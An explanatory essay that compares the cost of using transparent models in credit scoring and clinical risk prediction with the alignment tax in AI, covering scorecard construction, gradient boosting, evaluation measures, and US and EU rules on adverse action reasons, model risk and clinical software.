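# Do the costs of transparency and safety shrink as a field matures? Evidence from credit scoring, clinical risk prediction and AI alignment

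## Transparent and flexible prediction models, and how the cost of transparency is measured

Lenders and hospitals use statistical models to estimate the probability that a borrower will default, or that a patient will develop a disease or die, from facts about that person. Some of these models fit on one page, such as a scorecard, which adds up points for a few characteristics like income and past late payments, so anyone can see how each one affected the score. A flexible model, such as a neural network or a large set of decision trees, learns curves and interactions from data without a form fixed in advance. It may predict better, but nobody can check it line by line. The transparency cost is any loss of predictive performance, extra development work or delay that a lender or hospital accepts by using a model people can read.

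AI developers face a similar choice. Alignment means making an AI system behave as its developers intend, and the alignment cost is the capability, work or time they give up to achieve it. Most writers call this cost the alignment tax or safety tax. The EA Forum's wiki entry on the subject defines it as the additional cost of making AI aligned, relative to unaligned AI. The wiki entry *Alignment tax* on the discussion site LessWrong forecasts a cost above zero, but not so high that nobody could use an aligned system. *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024) instead raises the possibility that alignment will make systems more useful, so that the cost falls below zero.

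Researchers have only a few years of measurements on language models, and the models keep changing, so forecasters borrow evidence from older fields. Owen Cotton-Barratt, in *Safety tax functions* (2024), separates "once-and-done" problems from "ongoing" ones. Lossy signals were a once-and-done problem, which engineers solved with error-correcting codes that they can now apply with little overhead. Computer security is an ongoing problem because each advance in the underlying systems opens new routes of attack. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, draw on a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals. Most use simple regression with a few handcrafted inputs, and the two infer that AI will spread slowly wherever errors have serious consequences. The list doesn't show how much accuracy institutions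 lose by using these simple models. Credit scoring is one of the few fields where researchers have measured that loss repeatedly.

### How a scorecard is built

*Deep Learning for Credit Scoring* (Gunnarsson, vanden Broucke and colleagues, 2021) traces statistical credit scoring to David Durand's work in 1941. A lender fits a model to past loans, uses it to estimate the probability that a new loan will default, and approves the loan if that probability is below a threshold. The usual model is logistic regression, which treats the logarithm of the odds as a weighted sum of the inputs. The odds here are the number of borrowers who repay for each one who defaults.

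Most of the work of building a scorecard comes before the regression. Poretschkin and Naeven (2026), in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, describe the standard workflow and build two complete scorecards from a public file of 150,000 borrowers. The developer first defines default, typically as a payment more than 90 days late within a set period. After cleaning the data and shortlisting characteristics, the developer divides each characteristic into ranges, called bins, with a separate bin for missing values. Good practice is to have at least 5% of borrowers in every bin, with some good and some bad cases in each, and to have risk only rise or only fall from one bin to the next. This last rule, called a monotonic constraint, often requires manual adjustment. Bücker, Szepannek and colleagues (2020), in *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning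 Models in Credit Scoring*, used an algorithm to bin the number of months since a borrower's last missed payment. The default rate rose and fell across the bins, so they merged two of them by hand.

Each bin then receives a number, its weight of evidence (WoE):

WoE = ln (share of all good borrowers who fall in the bin ÷ share of all bad borrowers who fall in the bin)

For example, 7,018 of the 105,000 borrowers in the public file's training data defaulted. The lowest monthly income bin, up to 2,692, holds 14,047 borrowers, of whom 1,236 defaulted. The bin therefore holds 13.1% of all borrowers who did not default and 17.6% of all who did, which gives it a value of ln (0.131 ÷ 0.176), or about −0.30. The highest bin, from 9,900 upwards, has a value of +0.45. A value of zero means that a bin's default rate equals the population average.

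The developer can use the same shares to check quickly whether a characteristic is predictive enough to include. For each bin, the developer multiplies the weight of evidence by the difference between the good and bad shares, then adds up the results to get the information value. Income has an information value of 0.072. By the rule of thumb in the textbook chapter *Logistic Regression and the Scorecard*, a value under 0.02 is not predictive and one from 0.02 to 0.1 is weak, so income stays in as a weak predictor.

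Using the weight of evidence, logistic regression finds one weight per characteristic instead of one per bin. A scorecard with 20 characteristics of eight bins each then needs 20 weights instead of 160. On a small sample, many of those 160 weights would fit noise.

What remains is a change of units, from log odds to points:

Score = offset + factor × ln (odds)

The lender chooses the odds that one particular score represents and the number of points that doubles the odds. If a score of 600 represents odds of 30 to 1 and every 20 points doubles the odds, the factor is 20 ÷ ln 2 = 28.85, and the offset is 600 − 28.85 × ln 30, or about 501.9. The documentation of Toad, a software package for building scorecards, has the same calculation for odds of 50 to 1 at 600 points, which gives an offset of 487.1.

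The example below scores an applicant on a card with three characteristics. The weights of evidence (WoE) come from Poretschkin and Naeven's hand-built scorecard, and the regression weights are round numbers chosen for illustration. Average odds in the population are 14 to 1, so the starting score is 501.9 + 28.85 × ln 14 = 578. Each characteristic adds 28.85 × regression weight × WoE.

| Characteristic | Applicant | WoE | Weight | Points |
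|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting score | | | | 578 |
| Monthly income | 4,500 | −0.227 | 0.35 | −2 |
| Payments 30 to 59 days late, last two years | 1 | −0.882 | 0.50 | −13 |
| Share of credit limits in use | 20% | +0.851 | 0.70 | +17 |
| Total | | | | 580 |

A score of 580 is 20 points below 600, so the odds of repayment are half of 30 to 1, or about 15 to 1. That is a default probability of roughly 6%. Without the late payment, the applicant would have gained 8 points on that line instead of losing 13 and scored 601, so one late payment roughly halved the odds. US law requires lenders to tell rejected applicants why, and a lender can read the reasons off the scorecard. Bücker and colleagues compare the applicant's points on each line with the average for that line and treat the largest shortfall as the main reason.

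### Gradient boosting, and an interaction that a scorecard misses

Because the points are simply added up, a late payment lowers every applicant's score by the same 21 points, whatever else is true of them. This is sometimes wrong. An invented rural lender, for example, has 4,000 borrowers, half with steady wages and half with seasonal income. In each group, half took loans with fixed monthly instalments and half took loans with flexible repayment dates. Wage earners repay reliably on fixed instalments but put off paying when the dates are flexible, while seasonal earners repay reliably on flexible dates but miss fixed ones.

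| Default rate (1,000 borrowers in each cell) | Fixed instalments | Flexible dates |
|---|---|---|
| Steady wages | 4% | 12% |
| Seasonal income | 12% | 4% |

The overall default rate is 8% for both wage earners and seasonal earners, and for each type of loan. Every weight of evidence is therefore zero, the scorecard gives no points for either characteristic, and all 4,000 borrowers get the same score, although half of them are three times as risky as the rest. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one input depends on the value of another.

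A decision tree can represent it easily. A tree sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, and two questions in a row (wages or seasonal, fixed or flexible) separate all four cells. Gradient boosting adds together many small trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. It works like this:

1. Start with the same prediction for everyone, here the average default rate of 8%.
2. Subtract the prediction from what happened to each borrower. The result is +0.92 for a borrower who defaulted and −0.08 for one who repaid.
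3. Fit a small tree to these errors. In the mismatched cells they average +4 percentage points, and in the matched cells −4.
4. Add a fraction of the tree's output to the predictions. With a fraction of one tenth, the prediction for mismatched borrowers moves from 8% to 8.4%.
5. Work out the errors again, fit the next tree to what is left, and continue until new trees no longer improve predictions on data held back for testing.

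After 20 trees, the predictions for this lender are within half a percentage point of the true rates. *Entity Embeddings of Categorical Variables* (2016) explains that each tree fits the plain residuals when the measure of error is squared error, as in the arithmetic above. With other measures, each tree fits the direction in which a small change in the prediction would reduce the error fastest. This is the "gradient" in the method's name. XGBoost, the most common version in credit research, also uses the curvature of the error to speed up fitting, and penalises complicated trees.

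The depth of the trees determines which interactions the model can include. A tree with a single split uses one variable, so a sum of such trees is still an additive model, with one readable curve per input. Trees with two levels add interactions between pairs of variables, and deeper trees add larger combinations. *Gradient boosting for extreme quantile regression* (2021) recommends going no deeper than three levels, partly because people find higher-order interactions difficult to interpret. Trees grow one split at a time, so if the table in the example is perfectly balanced, no first split looks useful. Real data usually have some small imbalance that gets the tree started.

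A boosted model is harder to read than a scorecard because it may contain hundreds of trees, and no table of points summarises them. Lenders who want reasons for a decision use a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model is built. When the model includes interactions, such an explanation is less clear-cut than a scorecard. Bücker and colleagues note that with one common method, the share of the score credited to each input depends on the order in which the analyst adds the inputs.

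A skilled scorecard developer who suspected the pattern in the rural lender's data could combine income type and loan type into one characteristic with four bins, or build separate cards for wage earners and seasonal earners. Either approach would then do as well as the trees. But somebody has to think of the combination, check it, and do the same for every other pair of inputs that might matter. A transparent model can therefore match a flexible one's accuracy but take more labour to build, and a study that compares only accuracy will not measure that labour.

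### AUC, KS and calibration

Most comparisons of the two kinds of model report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). This is the chance that the model gives a worse score to a randomly chosen bad case than to a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gets 0.5 and perfect ranking gets 1. Lenders often prefer the Gini coefficient, which is 2 × AUC − 1, so guessing gets 0 and perfect ranking still gets 1.

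Lenders also use the KS statistic, which *A Test to Compare KS Statistics* (Hand and Krzanowski, 2011) defines as the largest distance between the cumulative score distributions of the good and bad cases. In the rural example, a model that has found the interaction puts 75% of defaulters and 48% of borrowers who repaid in its high-risk group, so its KS is the difference, 27 points. The model's AUC is 0.64, compared with 0.5 for the scorecard. KS measures separation at the cut-off where it is widest, while the AUC averages over all cut-offs, so a flexible model may beat a scorecard on one measure and tie with it on the other.

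Neither measure tests calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed rates. For example, about 30% of patients given a 30% risk should have the event. Halving every probability that a model produces leaves its AUC unchanged, because the ranking stays the same, but a lender who sets interest rates from the halved probabilities will lose money and a doctor who relies on them will undertreat. *Calibration*, an article on medical prediction, calls this aspect of performance "often overlooked". The clinical review *Beyond AUC* says that a model with a high AUC but poor calibration and no net benefit is not ready for use on patients.

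Two studies can use the same measure and still make the same gap sound large or small. Suppose a scorecard has an AUC of 0.80 and a boosted model has 0.82.

| Way of stating the gap | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in AUC | 0.82 − 0.80 | 2 points |
| Gain relative to the scorecard's AUC | 0.02 ÷ 0.80 | 2.5% |
| Share of the distance to perfect ranking | 0.02 ÷ 0.20 | 10% |
| Difference in Gini | 0.64 − 0.60 | 4 points |
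| Gain relative to the scorecard's Gini | 0.04 ÷ 0.60 | 6.7% |

All five are correct. The 10% means that out of every 100 pairs of one good and one bad borrower, the scorecard puts 20 in the wrong order and the boosted model 18. The 2.5% is the least useful, since its baseline includes the 0.5 that guessing would achieve. The plain difference, given with the starting AUC, is the safest form because a reader can calculate the others from it. Published figures are often less clear. FICO (2018), in *Can Machine Learning Build a Better FICO Score?*, reported that neural networks and boosted trees improved on its own scorecards by "less than 2%" in KS. If the scorecards had a KS of 50, that could mean less than one point if the 2% is relative, or less than two if it is absolute.

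The choice of measure matters as much as the way the gap is stated. Poretschkin and Naeven built one scorecard by hand and let an algorithm choose the bins and characteristics for another. The AUCs were almost the same, at 0.8502 for the hand-built scorecard and 0.8517 for the algorithm's. On average precision, which gives more weight to finding the rare defaulters, the scores were 0.3602 and 0.3737, a relative gain of almost 4% for the algorithm. Both comparisons come from one split of one dataset, and chance can produce gaps of this size. In a test set with 100 defaulters and 900 good borrowers, the standard error of an AUC of 0.80 is roughly 0.03, which is larger than the whole gap in the invented example. Testing both models on the same borrowers reduces the uncertainty, because the same sampling variation affects both scores, but does not remove it. Hand and Krzanowski complained that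 people compared scorecards by their KS values without asking whether the difference could be due to chance.

### Performance, development work and delay

Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, divided alignment taxes into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, a post from around the end of 2022. A performance tax is a loss of capability compared with an unaligned baseline. A development tax is the effort and expense of aligning the model, in researchers' time, computing power and pay for the people who rate its answers. A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time between having a trained model and having one aligned well enough to release.

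Leike put rough numbers on each. A performance loss can be measured by how much extra computing the aligned model needs to catch up. If it must always produce two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. He guessed that InstructGPT, OpenAI's early model trained to follow instructions, cost 5 to 20% as much to develop as GPT-3, the model it was built on. The delay had fallen from about nine months for GPT-3 to about three, because the team could reuse data and code. Leike did not expect that saving to last indefinitely. He argued that once models do work that people struggle to evaluate, the old training methods will no longer be enough and developers will have to build new ones.

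The division fits scorecards well. Their performance cost is the gap in AUC, KS or calibration. Figures for development work and delay are harder to find, but FICO's test gives an indication of both. One analyst built the machine learning score in 40 hours, while the scorecards had taken five analysts a month, or 800 hours at 160 working hours each. By FICO's account, the scorecards predicted nearly as well but took about twenty times as much labour and about three weeks longer to build. FICO sells the scorecards, so it had some reason to find that they predict nearly as well, but no such reason to exaggerate how long they take to build.

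Those hours cover only building the model. A flexible model can require more work afterwards, when validators, auditors and regulators want to know what it does, and *Logistic Regression and the Scorecard* argues that a 1% gain from boosted trees is often not worth this extra oversight. FICO said it kept its old model because the new one was difficult to explain. Over its lifetime, a transparent model may take less work overall, even if it took more to build.

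Alignment research does not always measure all three. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which adds synthetic text to a model's training data to improve its behaviour, counts lost capability and complexity of implementation in the safety tax, but not delay. The baseline also differs from the one in credit scoring. A scorecard and a boosted model do the same job on the same applicants, so the gap between them is easy to interpret, but an unaligned language model is often a worse product than an aligned one. In OpenAI's tests, people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Measured against what customers wanted, that model's performance tax was negative, even though early versions of InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests of question answering and translation.

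## What the law asks of credit and clinical prediction models

Laws in the United States and the European Union affect which prediction models lenders and hospitals can use in practice, but none of the rules described here includes a list of permitted algorithms. The rules differ in who must understand the model and how well. US lending law entitles a rejected applicant to the reasons for that decision. Bank supervisors want a bank's own experts to know a model well enough to challenge it. European data protection law entitles people to an explanation of how a company used their data to score them. The test in US medical device law is whether a doctor can check a recommendation without relying on the software. A bank that gives four accurate reasons for each refusal by a boosted model could satisfy US lending law but still fail to meet the supervisors' standard if nobody at the bank knows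 how the model would behave in a recession.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) prohibits discrimination in lending. Since 1976 it has also required lenders to give reasons when they turn down an applicant or take other adverse action, such as closing an account. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, a lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant, and must either give the specific reasons or explain that the applicant can ask for them. It is not enough to tell applicants that they missed the qualifying score or did not meet the lender's internal standards.

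*Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of its regulation, requires reasons that "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender may not omit a main reason because it would puzzle the applicant. If the age of the applicant's car was a main reason for the denial, the notice has to say so. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted, so "length of residence" is acceptable without any mention of whether the residence was too short. The interpretation sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help. A notice can therefore list the factors that hurt an applicant without showing how much each one counted or what would have been good enough.

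When a lender bases a refusal on a credit report and uses a credit score, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to disclose the score and a second list, which gives the key factors behind the score. The U.S. Code's *Disclosures to consumers* defines these as the reasons that lowered this person's score, in order of their effect on it. The list is limited to four factors, plus the number of recent credit enquiries if that was also a factor. It cannot replace the ECOA reasons, or be replaced by them, because they explain the lender's decision rather than the score. It is also more demanding in one respect, because the company that produces the score must be able to measure the size of each factor's effect to rank them.

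The CFPB applied the ECOA rules to complex models in two circulars. The CFPB's *Circular 2022-03* (2022) warned that a lender cannot excuse a missing or inaccurate explanation by saying its technology is too complicated to understand. An endnote added that post hoc explanations only approximate a model, so lenders who use them must be able to validate their accuracy. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) dealt with lenders who give their reasons by ticking boxes on the bureau's sample form. If an algorithm rejects someone because of their profession, ticking "insufficient projected income" would probably break the law, even if the lender sees the profession as a sign of future income. A lender that cuts a customer's credit limit because of where they shop would probably have to name the type of shop instead of writing "purchasing history".

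In May 2025 the CFPB (2025) withdrew dozens of guidance documents, including both circulars (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). But the bureau had described the circulars as policy statements that imposed no legal requirements, and the provisions they relied on are still in Regulation B and its interpretation. The withdrawal did remove the bureau's explicit statement that lenders must validate post hoc explanations. A lender that sends out wrong reasons still breaks the accuracy rule, whether or not it tested its explanation method first.

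The CFPB then amended Regulation B itself, effective July 21, 2026. The main change removed the "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a practice that harmed a protected group even if the lender did not intend to discriminate. Fair-housing and other groups have sued to overturn the amendments, and Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that written arguments will continue until January 2027. The amendments cover discrimination claims, the discouragement of applicants and special-purpose credit programmes, but do not change the rules on giving reasons.

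### Deriving the reasons from a scorecard

The CFPB's interpretation describes two acceptable methods for choosing the reasons and allows any other that gives substantially similar results. Both rank the applicant's characteristics by how far their points fall short of a comparison group's average, as in the previous section. The comparison group is either all applicants or those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark.

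The two can give different answers. Suppose a lender uses the three-characteristic scorecard from the previous section, with its starting score of 578, and approves anyone who scores at least 600. An applicant has a monthly income of 4,500 and one late payment, and loses 5 points for using too much of her credit limits. Her score is 558. The averages below are invented.

| Characteristic | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
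|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | −2 | +1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Payments 30 to 59 days late | −13 | +7 | 20 | +4 | 17 |
| Share of credit limits in use | −5 | +18 | 23 | +8 | 13 |
| Score, including the starting 578 | 558 | 604 | 46 | 590 | 32 |

Her main problem is how much of her credit she uses if the lender compares her with people who barely passed, or the late payment if it compares her with all applicants. The lender may use either method. The choice hardly matters here, because both reasons would go on the notice, but a lender that scores 20 characteristics and has room for only four reasons might have to leave one of them out.

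Even on a scorecard, then, the reasons depend partly on a choice that the law leaves to the lender. After making that choice, the lender only has to subtract. The shortfalls add up exactly to the gap between her score and the group's average, and anyone with the table can check them.

### Deriving the reasons from boosted trees

With boosted trees, the lender has to calculate each characteristic's contribution in another way. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, describe comparisons with applicants who narrowly passed, in line with one of the CFPB's two methods. In outline, a lender can do it like this:

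1. Collect past applicants whose estimated risk was at or just below the cut-off.
2. Subtract the log odds of default that the model gives one of them from the log odds it gives the rejected applicant. The difference is the gap to explain.
3. Start with the passing applicant's record and swap in the rejected applicant's characteristics one at a time, noting how far each swap moves the prediction.
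4. Repeat this for every possible order of swaps, since the order can affect the result, and take the average, which is called a Shapley value.
5. Average over the passing applicants, rank the characteristics and put the largest on the notice.

Some inputs have to be changed together. Sudjianto and Burakov treat a borrower's balance, credit limit and utilisation (the share of the limit in use) as one block, because changing only one would create a record no borrower could have.

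Two characteristics interact in the boosted model used by the rural lender from the previous section. The model predicts a 12% default rate for wage earners with flexible repayment dates and for seasonal earners with fixed instalments, and 4% for the other two groups. Suppose the lender rejects anyone above 8%, and a wage earner asks for flexible dates. The log odds of default are −1.99 at 12% and −3.18 at 4%, so his are 1.19 higher than those of anyone who passed.

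If the lender compares him with a wage earner who passed with fixed instalments, the two differ only in repayment schedule, so the schedule accounts for the whole gap. If it compares him with a seasonal earner who passed with flexible dates, they differ only in type of income, so income accounts for the whole gap. With equal numbers of both in the comparison group, each characteristic's share is half the gap, or 0.59.

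The result still depends on the order in which the lender adds the characteristics when it compares him with all 4,000 borrowers. The average log odds are the same for wage earners and seasonal earners, and for both types of loan, so the lender attributes none of the difference between his log odds and the average to the characteristic it adds first, and all of it to the second. Averaging the two orders again splits the difference equally.

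The lender can comply with Regulation B by listing both "type of income" and "repayment schedule". The model scored both, and the regulation does not require the lender to explain how they interacted. The notice would be accurate, but the applicant would not learn from it that the lender would have approved the same loan with fixed instalments.

Sudjianto and Burakov found a similar effect in simulated credit records. One rejected applicant had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of the credit available on his credit cards and other revolving accounts. When they compared him with a broad sample of people who narrowly passed, the delinquency contributed most to his rejection. When they kept the model and his record the same but compared him with people who had passed despite delinquency histories more like his, his credit use contributed most. This second group used 27% of their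 revolving credit on average.

The reasons derived from either a scorecard or boosted trees depend on the comparison group. With boosted trees, interactions between variables also make each variable's contribution depend on the rest of the applicant's record, so the lender has more choices to make, document and defend.

Lenders could also ask how much a characteristic adds to what the rest of an applicant's record shows. Sudjianto and Burakov call this the characteristic's conditional weight of evidence. Suppose an applicant's estimated chance of default is 10% based on everything except revolving credit, and taking revolving credit into account raises it to 20%. The odds of default rise by a factor of 2.25, so the conditional weight of evidence is ln 2.25, or about 0.81.

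This is useful to a credit analyst, but the two authors say it is not an adverse action reason. If a file records the same delinquency twice, each record adds nothing once the other is known, so both get a value of zero, even if the delinquency is why the model rejected the applicant. The adverse action notice has to explain the score the lender used.

### Model risk guidance for US banks

US banks also have to satisfy their supervisors. From 2011 the main document was SR 11-7, a Federal Reserve letter on how banks should limit the damage from wrong or misused models. It called for thorough documentation, tests against real outcomes and "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent of the developers and have enough influence to get the model changed. Banks could still use complex models, but these took more work to approve because people other than the developers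 had to understand their assumptions and limits.

The three federal banking agencies replaced SR 11-7 on April 17, 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge and counts complexity as a source of risk. It divides validation into checking the model's design, comparing its predictions with outcomes, and continuing to monitor it. For some models, the agencies accept that examining the theory behind the design may be less practical than using interpretability measures or benchmarking against other models. These alternatives suit boosted trees, because a validator can test how the predictions respond to each input and compare them with a scorecard's.

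The new guidance is also narrower and weaker. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, whereas SR 11-7 had no size threshold, according to the consultancy Management Solutions. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the new guidance, but they can still act if poor control of models leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. The guidance covers boosted credit models but not generative AI or AI agents. A bank that buys a score from a vendor should still validate it, even if the vendor keeps the code secret.

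The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also rescinded its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models in *Model Risk Management* (2026). It said that the agencies planned to request information about banks' use of AI. In just under a year, US regulators had withdrawn both the circulars that applied the rules on giving reasons to complex algorithms and the guidance that had governed banks' models for 15 years, but the legal duty to give accurate reasons remained.

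### Capital models in Europe

European supervisors have more direct power over some models because they determine how much capital a bank must hold against losses. Under the internal ratings-based approach, which the Basel Committee of bank supervisors introduced in 2004, a bank can use its own estimates of the probability of default in the capital formula. If the bank estimates a 1% probability of default on a home loan and would lose 20% of the balance in a default, the capital requirement is about 2.0% of the loan. If it estimates a 0.5% probability instead, the requirement falls to about 1.25%.

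A bank therefore gains from estimates that are too low, so a supervisor has to care about calibration as well as ranking. EU law requires such models to predict well, to use inputs that form a reasonable basis for the prediction, and to leave room for human judgement and oversight, but it does not list approved methods.

The bank needs permission before using the model this way. In the euro area, the European Central Bank (ECB) grants it to the largest banks, and the ECB (2025) explains in its guide to internal models how it assesses applications. In the July 2025 edition, the ECB added a section on machine learning after banks asked for clarification. It accepts machine learning if the bank can explain the model and if better performance justifies the extra complexity. Management Solutions' *Updates to the supervisory guides on internal models (EGIM, EGAM and EGMA)* confirms that the June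 2026 edition kept both conditions.

Under the second condition, a bank applying to use boosted trees has to show how much better they perform than a simpler model, and a small improvement may not be enough. Lenders that use a model only to accept or reject applicants, and not to calculate capital, do not need this permission.

### Automated decisions and the EU's AI Act

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect a person. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The court rejected the credit agencies' argument that the restriction did not apply to them because they only supplied a score and the lender made the decision. The ruling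 depends on how heavily the lender relies on the score, so it applies equally to a simple scorecard and a neural network.

In February 2025 the court ruled on what an explanation must contain, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. If the agency claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the customer's interest in the explanation against the agency's interest in secrecy.

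The court suggested that an agency could explain how far different personal data would have led to a different result. Unlike a list of adverse action reasons, this explanation is easy to produce with a flexible model. The rural lender only has to rerun its model with fixed instalments to see that the wage earner's risk falls from 12% to 4%. It does not have to work out how much of the prediction is due to his income and how much to his repayment schedule. The European explanation would therefore give him information that the US notice leaves out. Finding a useful change is harder when a model has hundreds of inputs, many of which the applicant cannot alter.

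The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, classes AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except when it is used to detect fraud. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep technical documentation, allow for human oversight, and make the system transparent enough for users to interpret its output. People affected by a decision can ask the lender to explain the system's role in it.

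These high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed in May 2026 to postpone them until December 2, 2027.

The AI Act does not list permitted algorithms, but whether it applies may depend on the method used. It covers systems that infer from their inputs how to generate an output, and it is unclear whether a scorecard does this. Poretschkin and Naeven built their two scorecards to examine this question. If hand-built scorecards are exempt, lenders will have a reason to keep them that is unrelated to accuracy.

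### Clinical software in the United States

In medicine, transparency can determine whether the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates a prediction model. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that supports clinical decisions is not a medical device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with medical information about a patient, and it must support a health professional's decisions with recommendations. It must also let the professional check the basis of each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

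The last condition matters most for flexible models. In guidance from 2022, the FDA recommended that developers tell clinicians what the software is for, which patients it suits, what inputs it needs, what data they built it on and how well it performed in validation. It also asked for a plain-language summary of the method and listed statistical modelling and machine learning among its examples, so a boosted model can qualify in principle. But clinicians would need an explanation of the boosted model good enough to let them disagree with it, whereas they can check a points-based risk score by redoing the arithmetic at the bedside.

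Software that fails the test is regulated as a medical device and may need FDA review before sale. So an opaque model can take longer to reach patients than a readable one, whereas in FICO's comparison the scorecards took longer to build.

The FDA relaxed part of the guidance in January 2026. The 2022 version had treated software as a device if it gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options. Under the revised version, the agency does not intend to enforce device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met. The fourth condition is in the statute, so the agency could not remove it.

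A separate rule from the federal health IT office covers the electronic record systems through which hospitals run many of these models. Since January 2025, developers who want federal certification for their record systems have had to let users see 31 facts about any predictive tool they supply. These include the tool's purpose, its inputs, the data used to train it, known risks, and measures of validity and fairness from testing. The rule sets no minimum accuracy and does not require that anyone be able to understand how a tool reached an individual prediction. Whether the tool is a neural network or a one-page risk score, compliance depends on complete documentation. In December 2025 the office proposed removing these disclosure requirements as part of a wider effort to reduce regulation.

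## Why transparency costs might shrink, and why they might not

Lenders and hospitals can lawfully use flexible models if they meet the conditions above, so the case for keeping a transparent model depends partly on how much performance it gives up. At any date t, that loss is:

C(t) = F(t) − T(t)

F(t) is the performance of the best flexible model anyone can build with the methods and data available at time t, and T(t) is the performance of the best transparent model on the same cases. The cost of transparency is the gap between them, which shrinks when T rises faster than F and grows when F rises faster than T. The following example shows how F and T might change over 15 years for an invented lender.

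| Year | Best flexible model (AUC) | Best transparent model (AUC) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 3 points |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 3 points |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 1 point |
| 15 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 4 points |

For the first five years, flexible models and scorecards improve equally, so the transparency cost stays the same. Flexible models then stop improving while scorecard developers keep finding useful combinations of inputs, and the cost falls to 1 point. By year 15, the lender has gained access to applicants' bank transactions. The flexible model gains more from the new data, so the cost rises above its starting level, even though the scorecard is better than ever.

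A flexible model stops improving once it has used all the information in its inputs. For the rural lender described earlier, no model based only on income type and loan type can beat an AUC of 0.64. A new input, such as rainfall in the growing season, could raise that limit. The gap between the flexible model and the scorecard would then widen only if the flexible model could make better use of the rainfall data.

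### Diminishing returns, drift and doubtful labels

The statistician David Hand argued in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (2006) that simple models capture most of the achievable gain in accuracy, and that the remaining gain is often so small that it disappears in practice.

Part of the reason is that inputs overlap. Suppose every input has a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome and with every other input. By Hand's formula, the first input explains 25% of the variation in the outcome, the second adds 8.3%, the third 4.2% and the fourth 2.5%. All further inputs together add at most another 10%. Hand expected added complexity to bring diminishing returns in the same way.

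To check, he picked ten public datasets at random, none of them about lending. On each, he compared linear discriminant analysis, a method from 1936, with the best published result he could find. He measured both against a baseline that puts every case in the most common class. The linear method achieved 85% to 100% of the best method's improvement over that baseline. On diabetes data, for example, the error rate was 35% for the baseline, 22.1% for the linear method and 19.8% for the best method.

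Percentages like these can make a performance gap look smaller than it is. On one dataset, the linear method achieved 91% of the possible gain but made almost six times as many errors as the best method, 8.3% against 1.4%. Similarly, if a scorecard has an AUC of 0.80 and a boosted model has 0.82, the scorecard achieves 94% of the boosted model's gain over guessing but is still 0.02 behind. Hand's result is therefore compatible with a gap that never shrinks.

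Hand's argument about drift applies more directly to lending. A model learns from past borrowers, but the lender uses it on future ones, whose behaviour changes with prices, competition and the economy. Hand expected broad patterns to stay accurate for longer than the fine details that a flexible model picks up. He tested this on two-year personal loans that a large UK bank made in the 1990s. He trained a linear model and a decision tree on 2,500 customers, then scored 30,000 others in the order they had taken out their loans.

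The tree did better at first, but its lead began to fade around the 40,000th customer in the bank's records. That is roughly when the bank could first have used either model, because it had to wait two years to see how the training loans turned out. This result comes from one bank and a single tree, not a boosted model, and a lender that counts only first-year defaults would have a shorter wait. Hand's argument can still be tested, because it implies that a flexible model's lead should be smaller on loans made after the training period than on a random sample of loans from that period.

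Lenders also define the outcome somewhat arbitrarily. A lender that counts borrowers as defaulting when they are three months behind may later switch to four, which makes the details of a model fitted to the old definition less useful. Recording errors also make differences between groups look smaller than they are, so complicated patterns become especially hard to estimate. If a lender records 2% of good borrowers as bad and 2% of bad borrowers as good, a group whose true odds of repayment are 50 to 1 appears to have odds of about 25 to 1.

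Other researchers accepted some of this but disputed how much followed from it. Jerome Friedman, who developed gradient boosting, replied in *Comment* (2006) that a method can be overhyped and still be important progress. Stine, in a separate *Comment*, had expected someone with Hand's experience to give more real examples of complex models failing. Holte's *Elaboration on Two Points* (2006) added evidence of diminishing returns. But it also described a way to compare models when nobody knows how common each class will be or how serious each kind of error will be, so such uncertainty need not make small differences between models meaningless.

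In *Rejoinder*, Hand agreed that the field had made substantial advances and that drift was probably a minor problem for tasks such as reading zip codes. In the original article, he had guessed that the next advances would come from more powerful data storage and processing. If so, F(t) can start rising again after a long pause.

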